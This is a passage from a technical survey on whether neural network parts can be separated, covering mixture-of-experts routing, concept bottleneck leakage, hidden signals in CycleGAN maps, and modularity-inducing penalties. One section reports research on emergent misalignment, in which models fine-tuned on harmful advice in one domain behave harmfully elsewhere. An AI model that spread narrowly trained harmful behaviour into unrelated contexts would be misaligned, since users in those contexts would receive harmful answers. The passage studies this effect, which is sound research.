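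Equal use of experts doesn't imply that they specialise, and encouraging it can work against specialisation by subject. Suppose experts 1 and 2 share all legal text equally, and experts 3 and 4 share all mathematics equally. On a batch with equal amounts of both, the balancing loss is 1. On a batch of legal text alone, experts 1 and 2 each take half, and the loss rises to 2. The balancing loss therefore pushes the router to send some of the legal text to the mathematics experts.

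*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that this pressure spreads each subject over many experts when batches are small. Even a large batch may not prevent this, because training divides it among many processors and often computes the balancing loss separately on each share. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) notes that memory limits can reduce a share to a single sequence of text.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a theoretical version of this argument. In their simplified model, each token's representation is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part specific to that token. They prove that a router that nearly minimises a simplified balancing loss must ignore the common part. In a batch of legal text, the common part would include whatever marks the text as legal. They found that the common part was suppressed in the deeper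 layers of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, but found no sign of this in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the use of its experts without one. The two models also differ in their optimisers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

### What experts respond to

Early analyses found little specialisation by subject, though *Demons in the Detail* (2025) summarises them as finding some by token. The best known analysis is in the 2024 report on Mixtral, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. Mixtral may not be typical, however. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think its developers probably made the experts by copying a trained network, which would explain why the experts differed so little.

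Later measurements show clear patterns in which tokens newer models' routers send to each expert. The router's scores are weighted sums of the token's representation, so similar representations must get similar scores. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text as in code. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where the representation depends more on context. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) replaced the trained router with one that tracks the average input of each expert and sends tokens to the best match. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. Much of what a router learns therefore seems to be how to group similar inputs.

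These groups don't match school subjects very well. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages in which each contributed most. Most of the descriptions were of narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and they were usually good enough for another model to recognise which passages activated the expert. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert, and counted how many of about 50 clusters, grouped by meaning, those features fell into. The average was about 11, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random.

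The two results are compatible if an expert has one prominent task and many lesser ones. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts also take on such mixtures because sharing an expert between unrelated features has the same advantage as sharing a unit between features that rarely occur together.

Ye and colleagues found clearer patterns in the path a token takes through the experts of several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon in a clock time follows a different path from a colon in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" shares a path with its Chinese equivalents. A path is hard to remove, though, because each of its experts also lies on many other paths.

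Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the units inside the experts of six models. For each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, they picked the 6.25% of units in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these units, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% by chance. The units that served only one kind of text clustered in certain experts, and the router sent those experts more of that text than of other kinds. But the same experts also held units for other subjects. This explains how one study can find that experts prefer certain subjects while another finds no experts devoted to them.

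### Does it matter which expert runs?

Even if an expert receives mostly tokens of a certain kind, other experts might process them the same way. An experimenter can test this by sending one of those tokens to a different expert and checking whether the output changes.

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) took the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router favours for Chinese religious words and forced them on during neutral English prompts by raising their scores. English religious words became seven times as probable as with random experts forced on at the same nominal weight, so the experts do compute different things.

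The effect appeared only when the religious experts had a large weight. It vanished when they had an equal share among the eight experts that process each token in this model. Even strong forcing hardly changed the topic of the model's writing, since religious words remained improbable. Forcing a format worked much better. When Athmaram and colleagues sent a colon in Python code along the path for clock times, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. They think the format persists because each digit makes another digit more likely.

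### Removing experts

Forcing an expert on doesn't show whether an ability depends on it in normal use, so other experiments remove experts that the router has selected.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed single experts from three models and measured how well the models then predicted the next token. They ranked the active experts by four statistics, including how often the router used them, and compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts. None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage.

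Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, an open model with eight active experts per token. In the layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight lowered the probability of the correct next token by an average of at most about 8%. In the last layer, it fell by 35%. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so most of a token's information can pass through a damaged layer intact, and other layers may make up for the loss. So a weak effect from removing one expert doesn't prove that the expert did nothing. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) adds that replacing an expert also changes which experts the model selects afterwards.

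Removing a single expert sometimes has a large effect. In a model with a custom router, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that deleting one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable selective loss when they removed one expert from the religion or clock-time path, but they call this test inconclusive.

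In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) report the most direct test of whether groups of experts hold separate abilities. They studied Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. They used routing statistics to choose 16 experts for each of three languages and three skills, and fixed these choices before removing any experts. They measured damage as the rise in prediction loss. A group passed the test only if removing it damaged its own ability more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every other ability at most a third as much as its own.

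| Group removed | Damage to its own ability | Threshold from random groups | Worst damage to another ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures, though Spanish barely does. Only Arabic still passes when we account for the uncertainty in the figures. The mathematics result also depends on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively.

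The choice of groups may be part of the problem. Salomone and colleagues appear to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. Searching each layer separately might find groups that separate abilities better. The result is good evidence that routing statistics are a poor guide to removable abilities, but weaker evidence that the model has no removable abilities.

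The method may work better on narrower targets. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) picked experts for individual factual questions. Removing them often, though far from always, made the model fail the question. The damage was fairly specific, since removing these experts harmed the model's answers to other questions only slightly more than removing random experts did.

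### Designs meant to sharpen specialisation

Many models include shared experts, which process every token. These are meant to take over computations that all text needs, so that the other experts don't each have to learn them. The removal tests show little sign that this is enough to make the other experts specialise. Command A+ has a shared expert, as do two of the three models that Engmann and colleagues tested, but none of these studies compared otherwise identical models with and without one.

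Another remedy is to compute the balancing loss over the whole batch, so that a legal document can use a few experts as long as other documents use the rest. *Demons in the Detail* compared this with balancing over small parts of the batch, in models of up to 43 billion parameters. Balancing over the whole batch improved performance, and the models then used some experts much more for mathematics than for other text. This difference in routing doesn't show whether removing those experts would remove the models' mathematical ability. The method requires processors to exchange counts of the tokens sent to each expert during training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that an exact version would also have to delay the gradient computation until all the counts are in, or run the routers in advance.

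*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) went further by restricting each document to a single pool of experts. The router averages its probabilities over all tokens in the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's eight active experts from this pool. The pool size varies at random between documents, so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. The method uses no subject labels. It was important to balance expert use over a large set of documents, because balancing it within a few would have worked against restricting each document to its pool.

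Wang, Bhagia and Min trained this model and a standard one on a trillion tokens each, then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions in that subject, and the new one lost about 1. With an eighth left, the standard model lost about 15 points and the new one about 3. The standard model already had a shared expert and apparently also used the wider balancing, so those two measures hadn't made its experts usable in small groups.

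The cost shows when all experts are available:

| Test | Standard model | Pools by document |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min's model did slightly worse than the other on four of the five, though they describe the two as matching. That small loss is worth accepting if a user can then run the model with a fraction of the memory.

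As with the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, keeping only a subject's experts shows that they are nearly enough for that subject, but not that the model would lose its ability in the subject without them. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts to withhold risky knowledge, but leave this to future work.

### What the architecture was built for

Designers adopted mixture-of-experts layers to save computation. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) explains that using only a few experts for each input lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. Command A+, for example, has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. This saving doesn't require any expert to have a function that a person could name, or to work without the others.

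Standard training rewards good predictions and equal use of the experts, but not separate abilities. The layer also adds the experts' outputs, so one expert's output can offset another's errors, as in the ensembles of Webb and colleagues. The weak separation in ordinary models therefore shows that dividing a network into experts isn't enough to separate its abilities. It is much weaker evidence about what joint training could achieve, because Wang, Bhagia and Min got far more self-sufficient groups from the same architecture by changing the routing rule. A stronger test would be to reward separation during training, then delete each group in turn and measure both its intended ability and all the others.

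## Can parts that were trained together be inspected or replaced one at a time?

Parts that were trained together often can't be inspected or replaced one at a time, because joint training lets each part depend on details of its neighbours that the designer never specified. An engineer can read a part's output correctly and still miss information that the next part uses. Correcting an error in that output can also make the network's final answer worse. Training the parts separately avoids much of this problem but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

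### Named concepts between two parts

In most of the networks described so far, the parts pass each other numbers whose meaning nobody chose. In a concept bottleneck model, these numbers are scores for named concepts, so a person can read them. The first part computes the scores from the input, and the second part computes the answer from those scores. Unlike the modules of a neural module network, the first part learns from labels for its own output.

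*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which the first part scores a set of concepts and the second part predicts the answer from those scores. One model graded arthritis from knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. If the first part mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score and have the second part recalculate the grade.

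They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, each part learns from human labels, so the second part never sees the first part's scores until both are finished. In sequential training, the first part learns the concepts and stays fixed while the second part learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together from the loss

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}$$

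where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary undivided network. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues took accurate scores as a sign that a model's concepts match the human ones, but a score can be accurate and carry something else as well.

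### Why joint training adds to the scores

Suppose the right grade is the number of these two signs of disease that appear in the X-ray: a bone spur and a narrowed gap between the bones. Each appears in half of the X-rays, independently of the other. The designer has labels only for spurs, so the first part returns one score $s$, which should be 1 for a spur and 0 otherwise. If the scores are exact, they contain no information about whether the gap is narrowed, so the second part's best answer is $s + \tfrac12$, which is always half a grade off.

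Let both losses be squared errors, and take an X-ray with a narrowed gap and no spur. The right grade is 1, and the slope of the joint loss with respect to the score is

$$2\left(s + \tfrac12 - 1\right) + 2\lambda s$$

At the exact score of 0, this is −1. The concept term contributes nothing, because a squared error is flat at its minimum, so gradient descent raises the score however large $\lambda$ is. With $\lambda = 4$ and the second part held fixed, the score settles at 0.1. The same calculation for the other X-rays gives these scores:

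| Bone spur | Narrowed gap | Right grade | Exact score | Score after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

A flexible second part can now learn to turn the four scores into the four right grades. The mean squared error of the answers falls from 0.25 to 0, while that of the concept rises from 0 to only 0.01. This arrangement therefore has a lower joint loss for any $\lambda$ below 25, or below 2,500 if the offsets shrink to 0.01. When rounded, the scores look like the output of a perfect detector of bone spurs.

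This is leakage, which means that more information passes between the parts than their interface is meant to carry. Leakage can also make a right answer wrong when someone gives the model correct information. For example, an X-ray with a spur and a normal gap has a score of 0.9 and gets the right grade, 1. If a radiologist confirms the spur by setting the score to exactly 1, the second part receives a number halfway between 0.9 and 1.1. If it interpolates, it gives a grade of 1.5.

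### One concept nearly as good as ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training models on the X-ray task with a single concept each and comparing them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean squared error in the grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the first column.

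| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Jointly trained models did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than is possible from that concept's true value alone. The single concept score must therefore have encoded much of the information about the grade. With all ten concepts, the three methods have almost the same error, so a designer who looked only at those results would miss this.

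Separate training didn't guarantee that a concept score depended on the right part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the score for a bird's leg colour, and the maps didn't highlight the leg in either the joint or the independent model. They caution that such maps may be poorly suited to this purpose. But the result is plausible, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels. Any feature that identifies the species then predicts the leg colour, much as shape predicted colour in the network trained on yellow moons and red hearts.

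### Leakage without joint training

The first part's scores can carry more than the concepts they are meant to represent, even in sequential training, where the answer's error never reaches that part. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every four and five from the data, so the true concepts were always "no" and useless for the task. A second part trained on the scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the scores had carried only the concepts.

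This happens because a score is a degree of confidence. Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the score for "four" reflects roughly where an image lies among all the images, and the second part can use that information. The sequential models of Margeloiu and colleagues show a milder form of the same effect. On nine of the ten concepts, they predicted the grade slightly better than the true concept did.

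Mahinpei and colleagues also tested models with a concept missing. The models had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the training labels gave the signs of only two. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Predictions based only on the two true signs can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because a quarter of such pairs are ties. A jointly trained model reached 0.999.

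Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to capture whatever the concepts leave out, but it did not consistently learn the missing sign, and it sometimes carried information about the labelled signs too. Nothing in the joint loss assigns the missing information to that unit.

When the parts are trained independently, the second part learns only from true labels, so it never learns to use any extra information the scores may still contain. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of that information. However, Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image in some detail.

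### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ its score, $y$ the right answer, $I$ mutual information and $H(y)$ the uncertainty about the answer. In the X-ray example, the uncertainty about the grade is 1.5 bits. Knowing whether there is a spur removes 0.5 bits, while the leaky score removes all 1.5. The difference is 1 bit, so the measure is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A second measure compares how much the scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

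These measures detect faults that accuracy misses. In one comparison on pictures of simple solids, two jointly trained models that differed only in the weight on the concepts, 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other, got every concept and every answer right. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts. The first model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, and the second did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the measure above and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

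Raising the weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above a weight of about 10 the models often learned the task poorly. Leakage grew when the concept list was incomplete, when scores could express more than yes or no, and when the second part was too simple for the task. Designers often make the second part a plain weighted sum so that people can follow it, but if the true rule isn't a weighted sum, joint training can build the missing steps into the scores.

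A low leakage score doesn't prove that the interface between parts is sound. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in an energy-based concept model, but this was because the model predicted its answer from the image and bypassed the concepts.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) try to remove the surplus information directly. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is nearly flat once a score is confidently on the right side, so the score can still vary to carry other information. They add a penalty that pulls the score towards 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", along with random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With this noise, offsets of 0.1 like those in the X-ray example could carry at most about 0.007 bits.

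They measured how much the scores revealed about properties outside the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal, as a share of the total uncertainty about those properties. The first two columns of results are for naming the shape of a solid in a synthetic scene, and the last two are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

| Strength of penalty | Excess information, solids | Accuracy, solids | Excess information, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
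|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On the solids, a strong penalty removed the leakage but also most of the accuracy, since the listed concepts contain little information about shape. At the low setting, excess information had fallen to 2.5%, yet every answer was still right, so the scores must still have contained the shape. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls, so it did not detect this. On the photographs the penalty changed little, and Almudévar and colleagues say that removing leakage completely remains difficult for such varied data.

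The ordinary models also kept information that the task didn't need, such as the orientation of the scene. A loss that rewards right answers gives no reason to add or delete such information.

### When the concepts don't cover the task

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because few concept lists cover everything an answer depends on and a model without leakage can't use what the list omits. The paper proposes letting this extra information through but keeping it separate from whatever a correction overwrites. In the X-ray example, the narrowed gap would need its own unit.

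To encourage this, he adds a loss on the model's answers when every concept is set to its true value, so the model trains under the conditions in which a person will later correct it. He tested this on birds, using only 22 concepts, and gave one model 500 extra unlabelled units.

| | Independent training, no extra units | 500 extra units and the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
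| Quality of concept scores (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The model with the extra units also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of each species' five largest weights fell on the same concepts as in the independently trained model, compared with 2.0 without the added loss. So spare units can work if the loss is lower when the second part uses the labelled ones.

This is good evidence that a designer can keep control over the named concepts without removing all leakage, but weaker evidence that she can understand the answers. Much of a 26-percentage-point gain comes from the extra units, and nobody knows what they represent. The five largest weights can also match even when hundreds of smaller ones together decide the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and says this is unavoidable when the concepts are incomplete. A designer who needs to explain every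 answer may still prefer the less accurate model.

### A photograph inside a map

Leakage can also occur through an interface that looks like an ordinary picture. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two networks together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and the other does the reverse. The loss rewards realistic pictures and recovery of the original photograph after a round trip through both networks.

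A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs fit the same map, and recovering the original perfectly should be impossible. Yet the second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that looked plain grey on the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked solid.

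A faint signal can carry a lot of data. If each colour value in a 256 by 256 pixel image can move up or down by one level without anyone noticing, the image can carry up to about 39 kilobytes of extra data, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

To check that the second network relied on this signal, Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the restored photograph nearly as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the result. Smooth noise, which changes larger patches together, did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in detail that a person would ignore, and an engineer who replaced the generated map with a real one would lose that information.

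The two networks adapted to each other during training. The second needed smaller and smaller changes in a map to produce a given photograph, which made the hidden signal easier for the first to write. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map to hold the extra information openly. The experience with spare concept units suggests that the channel alone might not stop the first network from hiding information.

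### Separating layers that learned together

Replacing a part is harder than inspecting it, because the new part has to produce outputs in the form the remaining parts were trained to use. The weather network with separate units and its rotated version both work perfectly, but if we join the first layer of the rotated network to the second layer of the separate one, a temperature of 1 and a humidity of 0 produce outputs of 0.71 and −0.71. A small extra layer that undoes the rotation would fix this exactly. Deep networks may differ by more than a rotation, and then such a simple adapter would not be enough.

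In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how strongly neighbouring layers depend on each other. They trained an eight-layer image classifier on 500 classes, to 62.5% accuracy. They then kept the first few layers fixed, reset the rest to random weights, and retrained those on the same images.

A good set of upper layers existed, because the experimenters had just deleted one. Training recovered the full accuracy when the first one or two layers were fixed, but not when the first three to six were, and accuracy fell most at four and five. With seven fixed, only the last layer had to be relearned, and accuracy was nearly back to normal. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that the middle layers had developed features that work only in combination, and that gradient descent could find the combination when it trained all the layers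 together but not when half of the combination was fixed.

They also kept lower layers from a network trained on 500 other classes, which added a second difficulty because the features might not suit the new classes. At layers three to five, most of the loss in accuracy still came from separating layers that had been trained together. The change of classes mattered more only at layers six and seven.

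When Yosinski and colleagues let the fixed layers learn too, the loss in accuracy disappeared. Networks that began with layers trained on the other classes were even about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from scratch. So a designer can reuse old parts as a starting point, but further training changes them from the versions she tested. The experiment used one architecture from 2014 and few runs, so the size of the loss may differ in current networks.

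### Changing one behaviour alone

To change what a finished model does in one kind of situation, designers usually fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. In 2025, researchers reported that the effects can spread much further than the examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes this finding, known as emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one domain also behave harmfully in unrelated contexts.

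A simple model shows how gradient descent could cause this. Let the harmfulness of medical advice be $u + v$, where $u$ affects advice on every subject and $v$ affects only medicine. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises their sum to 1. Like the weights for colour and shape in the earlier example, both rise to 0.5, so advice about money becomes half as harmful as the medical examples. Adding good examples from other subjects reduces this effect slowly. If each of $k$ other subjects has its own adjustable term and its own good examples, $u$ ends at $1/(k+2)$. With eight such subjects, the harmfulness of advice on any remaining subject still rises by 0.1.

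There is some evidence for a shared component like $u$. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that researchers have found similar directions in the activity of separately fine-tuned models, and that pushing activity along those directions changed the models' behaviour. It also reports that activity from one fine-tuned model can partly replace another's at three shared locations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. Activity measured before fine-tuning also predicted which questions would get bad answers afterwards, so the spread depends partly on how the original model was organised.

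A shared component would not necessarily be a flaw in that organisation. If a model uses one mechanism to decide whether to help or harm on every subject, it is reusing a function in a way that the networks that learned addition twice did not. The training examples fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice", and gradient descent moved towards both. To show that separate functions are mixed, an experimenter would have to find side effects on behaviour that does not share a purpose like this with the trained behaviour.

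The effect may be less stable than early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour, but finds that the result depends heavily on minor properties of the data. Most of the rapid repair that a few good examples seemed to produce came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and repair. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, so it remains unclear how much the spread of misbehaviour depends on one shared part.

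## Can penalties and noise during training produce separation?

Penalties and noise during training can separate functions if they make mixing increase the training loss. In small networks whose functions depend on different inputs, some of these methods give each function its own units. In larger networks, they have made connections sparser and circuits smaller, but there is little evidence that an engineer could then remove one function and keep the rest.

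### How much each penalty charges for mixing

We can check this quickly in the weather network by comparing the solution in which temperature and humidity each have their own unit with the same solution rotated by 45 degrees. We assume that temperature and humidity are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. To measure wiring length, we place the two units side by side, with one variable's input and output in line with each unit. Straight connections have length 1, and crossing connections have length 2.

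| Penalty | Separate | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Absolute weights times length | 4 | 8.49 |
| Squared activity, linear units | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared activity, ReLU units | 2.67 | 4.67 |

The last row includes the offsets of the ReLU units, which are larger for mixed units here because both variables can be extreme at once.

A penalty can't favour separation if it is equal for the mixed and separated solutions. Even a penalty that is higher for the mixed solution may fail. When a linear network learned to copy its inputs under an absolute-weight penalty, it became sparse but not modular. Training can also reduce the activity penalty without separating functions, because halving a unit's activity and doubling its outgoing weights cuts its penalty to a quarter and leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

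### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues found a penalty without this loophole by studying noise. While training their networks on the four unrelated functions described earlier, they added random noise to the value $h$ of every unit in the three hidden layers, with variance

$$\langle \eta^2 \rangle = \sigma^2 |h|^\alpha$$

and $\sigma = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise is equally strong in all units. With $\alpha = 1$, its variance is proportional to the unit's activity, roughly as in biological neurons, and with $\alpha = 2$ its standard deviation is. For a unit with an activity of 4, the standard deviation is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 respectively.

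To count modules, they measured how similar the units' incoming weights were, ignoring signs. If the units fall into four groups with no inputs in common, the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from these similarities, has exactly four eigenvalues of zero. The trained networks had four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a clear gap, when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but not when the noise was constant.

The reason becomes clear from the error that the noise adds. If unit $j$ feeds output $k$ through the weight $v_{kj}$, its noise changes that output by $v_{kj}\eta_j$. The noise in different units is independent and averages zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square the total change and average it. What remains is

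$$\Delta L = \sum_{k,j} v_{kj}^2\,\langle \eta_j^2 \rangle = \sigma^2 \sum_{k,j} v_{kj}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$, only the squared weights are left, and they don't distinguish the separate solution from the rotated one. With $\alpha = 2$, each squared outgoing weight is multiplied by the squared activity of the unit it comes from. Halving the activity and doubling the weights leaves this product unchanged, so the network can't use that rescaling to get around the penalty. In the weather network with ReLU units, the added error is $2.67\sigma^2$ for the separate solution and $4.67\sigma^2$ for the mixed one.

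Qian and colleagues turned this result into a penalty for deep networks by adding it up over the layers:

$$L_{\mathrm{WA}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k,j} \big(W^{(\ell)}_{kj}\big)^2\,\big|h^{(\ell)}_j\big|^\alpha$$

Networks trained with this penalty and no noise again formed four modules. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. Penalizing the product avoids this because a unit with weak outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it can stay active and come back into use.

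Dropout, which many designers already use, is noise of the same kind. If training switches off each unit 5% of the time, the mean squared change in a unit's value $h$ is $0.05h^2$, so the noise grows with activity, as in the case $\alpha = 2$. Dropout also produced modules in this task. But in Lange and colleagues' digit classifiers, it mainly made the units in a group near-copies of one another, so it can't be relied on to separate functions in other tasks.

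### Why linear networks stay mixed

Linear units need no offsets. In the linear weather network, the penalty with $\alpha = 2$ is $0.67\sigma^2$ for both solutions, so it does not favor separation. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with this noise to copy four inputs, and its wiring stayed dense. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units also became less modular than those with ReLU units. These functions flatten out for large inputs, which weakens the penalty.

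The training data can change the result for linear networks. Suppose only one input is nonzero in each example. A unit's activity is then proportional to a single incoming weight, and for $\alpha = 1$ the penalty on the unit becomes the sum of its squared outgoing weights times the sum of its absolute incoming weights. For the weather network, the total penalty is 2 for the separate solution and 2.83 for the rotated one, up to a common factor. Linear networks that Qian and colleagues trained on such inputs with this noise became modular.

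### Keeping the mixing that a task needs

A penalty on mixing could do harm if a task requires some mixing. Qian and colleagues tested this by rotating two of the four inputs by 45 degrees before applying the functions, or rotating two of the four results afterwards. In both cases, the penalty confined mixing to the layer where the task required it. With rotated inputs, the network combined the two inputs in its first layer and kept four separate groups from there on. With rotated results, it kept four groups until the last layer and combined the results there.

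These tests examined the wiring but did not include removing a module. The wiring is still good evidence in this task because each input has a separate route all the way to its output, unlike in the two copied weather networks.

The networks' behaviour also provides some evidence. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs on an output have to cancel out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. When Qian and colleagues added noise after training, networks trained with their penalty made smaller errors than those trained with a penalty on squared weights, provided there was enough training data for modules to form.

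### The price in accuracy and data

Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate, even when they were tested without noise. Qian and colleagues chose $\sigma = 0.1$ as a compromise.

The need for data is a greater obstacle. To learn that the first output doesn't depend on the second input, a network needs examples close enough together to show how the output changes with each input. Dividing the range of each of $D$ inputs into $m$ intervals gives $m^D$ cells. Each cell needs at least about $D$ examples, so the total is roughly $D\,m^D$. With five intervals, four inputs need about 2,500 examples, eight inputs about 3 million, and twenty inputs about $2 \times 10^{15}$. In experiments, the amount of data at which modules appeared did grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

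A designer who already knew how to divide the functions could avoid this drawback by building a separate network for each one. Training with the penalty can find a division she doesn't know, but only if the data are dense enough to show it.

### Five rules with the same inputs

Separating functions is harder when they use the same inputs. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$. The network had to return the last seven binary digits of each result on its own set of output units. The loss included a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and they repeated each condition 30 times.

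To see which rules a weight served, they either set it to zero and measured how much each rule's output changed, or estimated that change from the slope of the output with respect to the weight. If $p_r$ is the share of the weight's total effect that falls on rule $r$, its specialisation is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac15}{1 - \tfrac15}$$

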